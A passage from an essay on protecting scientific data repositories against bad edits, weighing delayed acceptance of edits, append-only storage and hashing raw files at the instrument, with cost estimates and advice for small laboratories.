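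Repositories could also delay edits, such as by keeping the old version as the default download for a week and marking the new one as pending. Vaid's results support this, because warnings were much more effective before acceptance. The delay achieves nothing unless somebody reviews the pending edits, and at 100,000 edits a day, a week's delay would leave 700,000 to review. It could also leave a dangerous error in place, so a correction that affects patients should carry an immediate public warning.

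Append-only storage, which keeps every earlier value, takes up little space. At 200 bytes per edit, 100,000 edits a day add up to about 7 gigabytes a year. Repositories would need an exception that lets them delete personal data exposed by mistake, with a permanent record of who approved each deletion. Keeping the old values lets staff undo a false edit, but it does not correct the copies that readers downloaded while the edit was in place.

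If these rules apply only at the repository, they can miss edits made before deposit. To detect those edits, the laboratory has to hash and timestamp each raw file at the instrument. If it also keeps the files, a reader can check them against the hashes, rerun the processing script and get a mean of 0 instead of 0.02. A small laboratory that can manage only two of these measures should probably choose hashing at the instrument and append-only storage, because neither requires anyone to judge individual edits.
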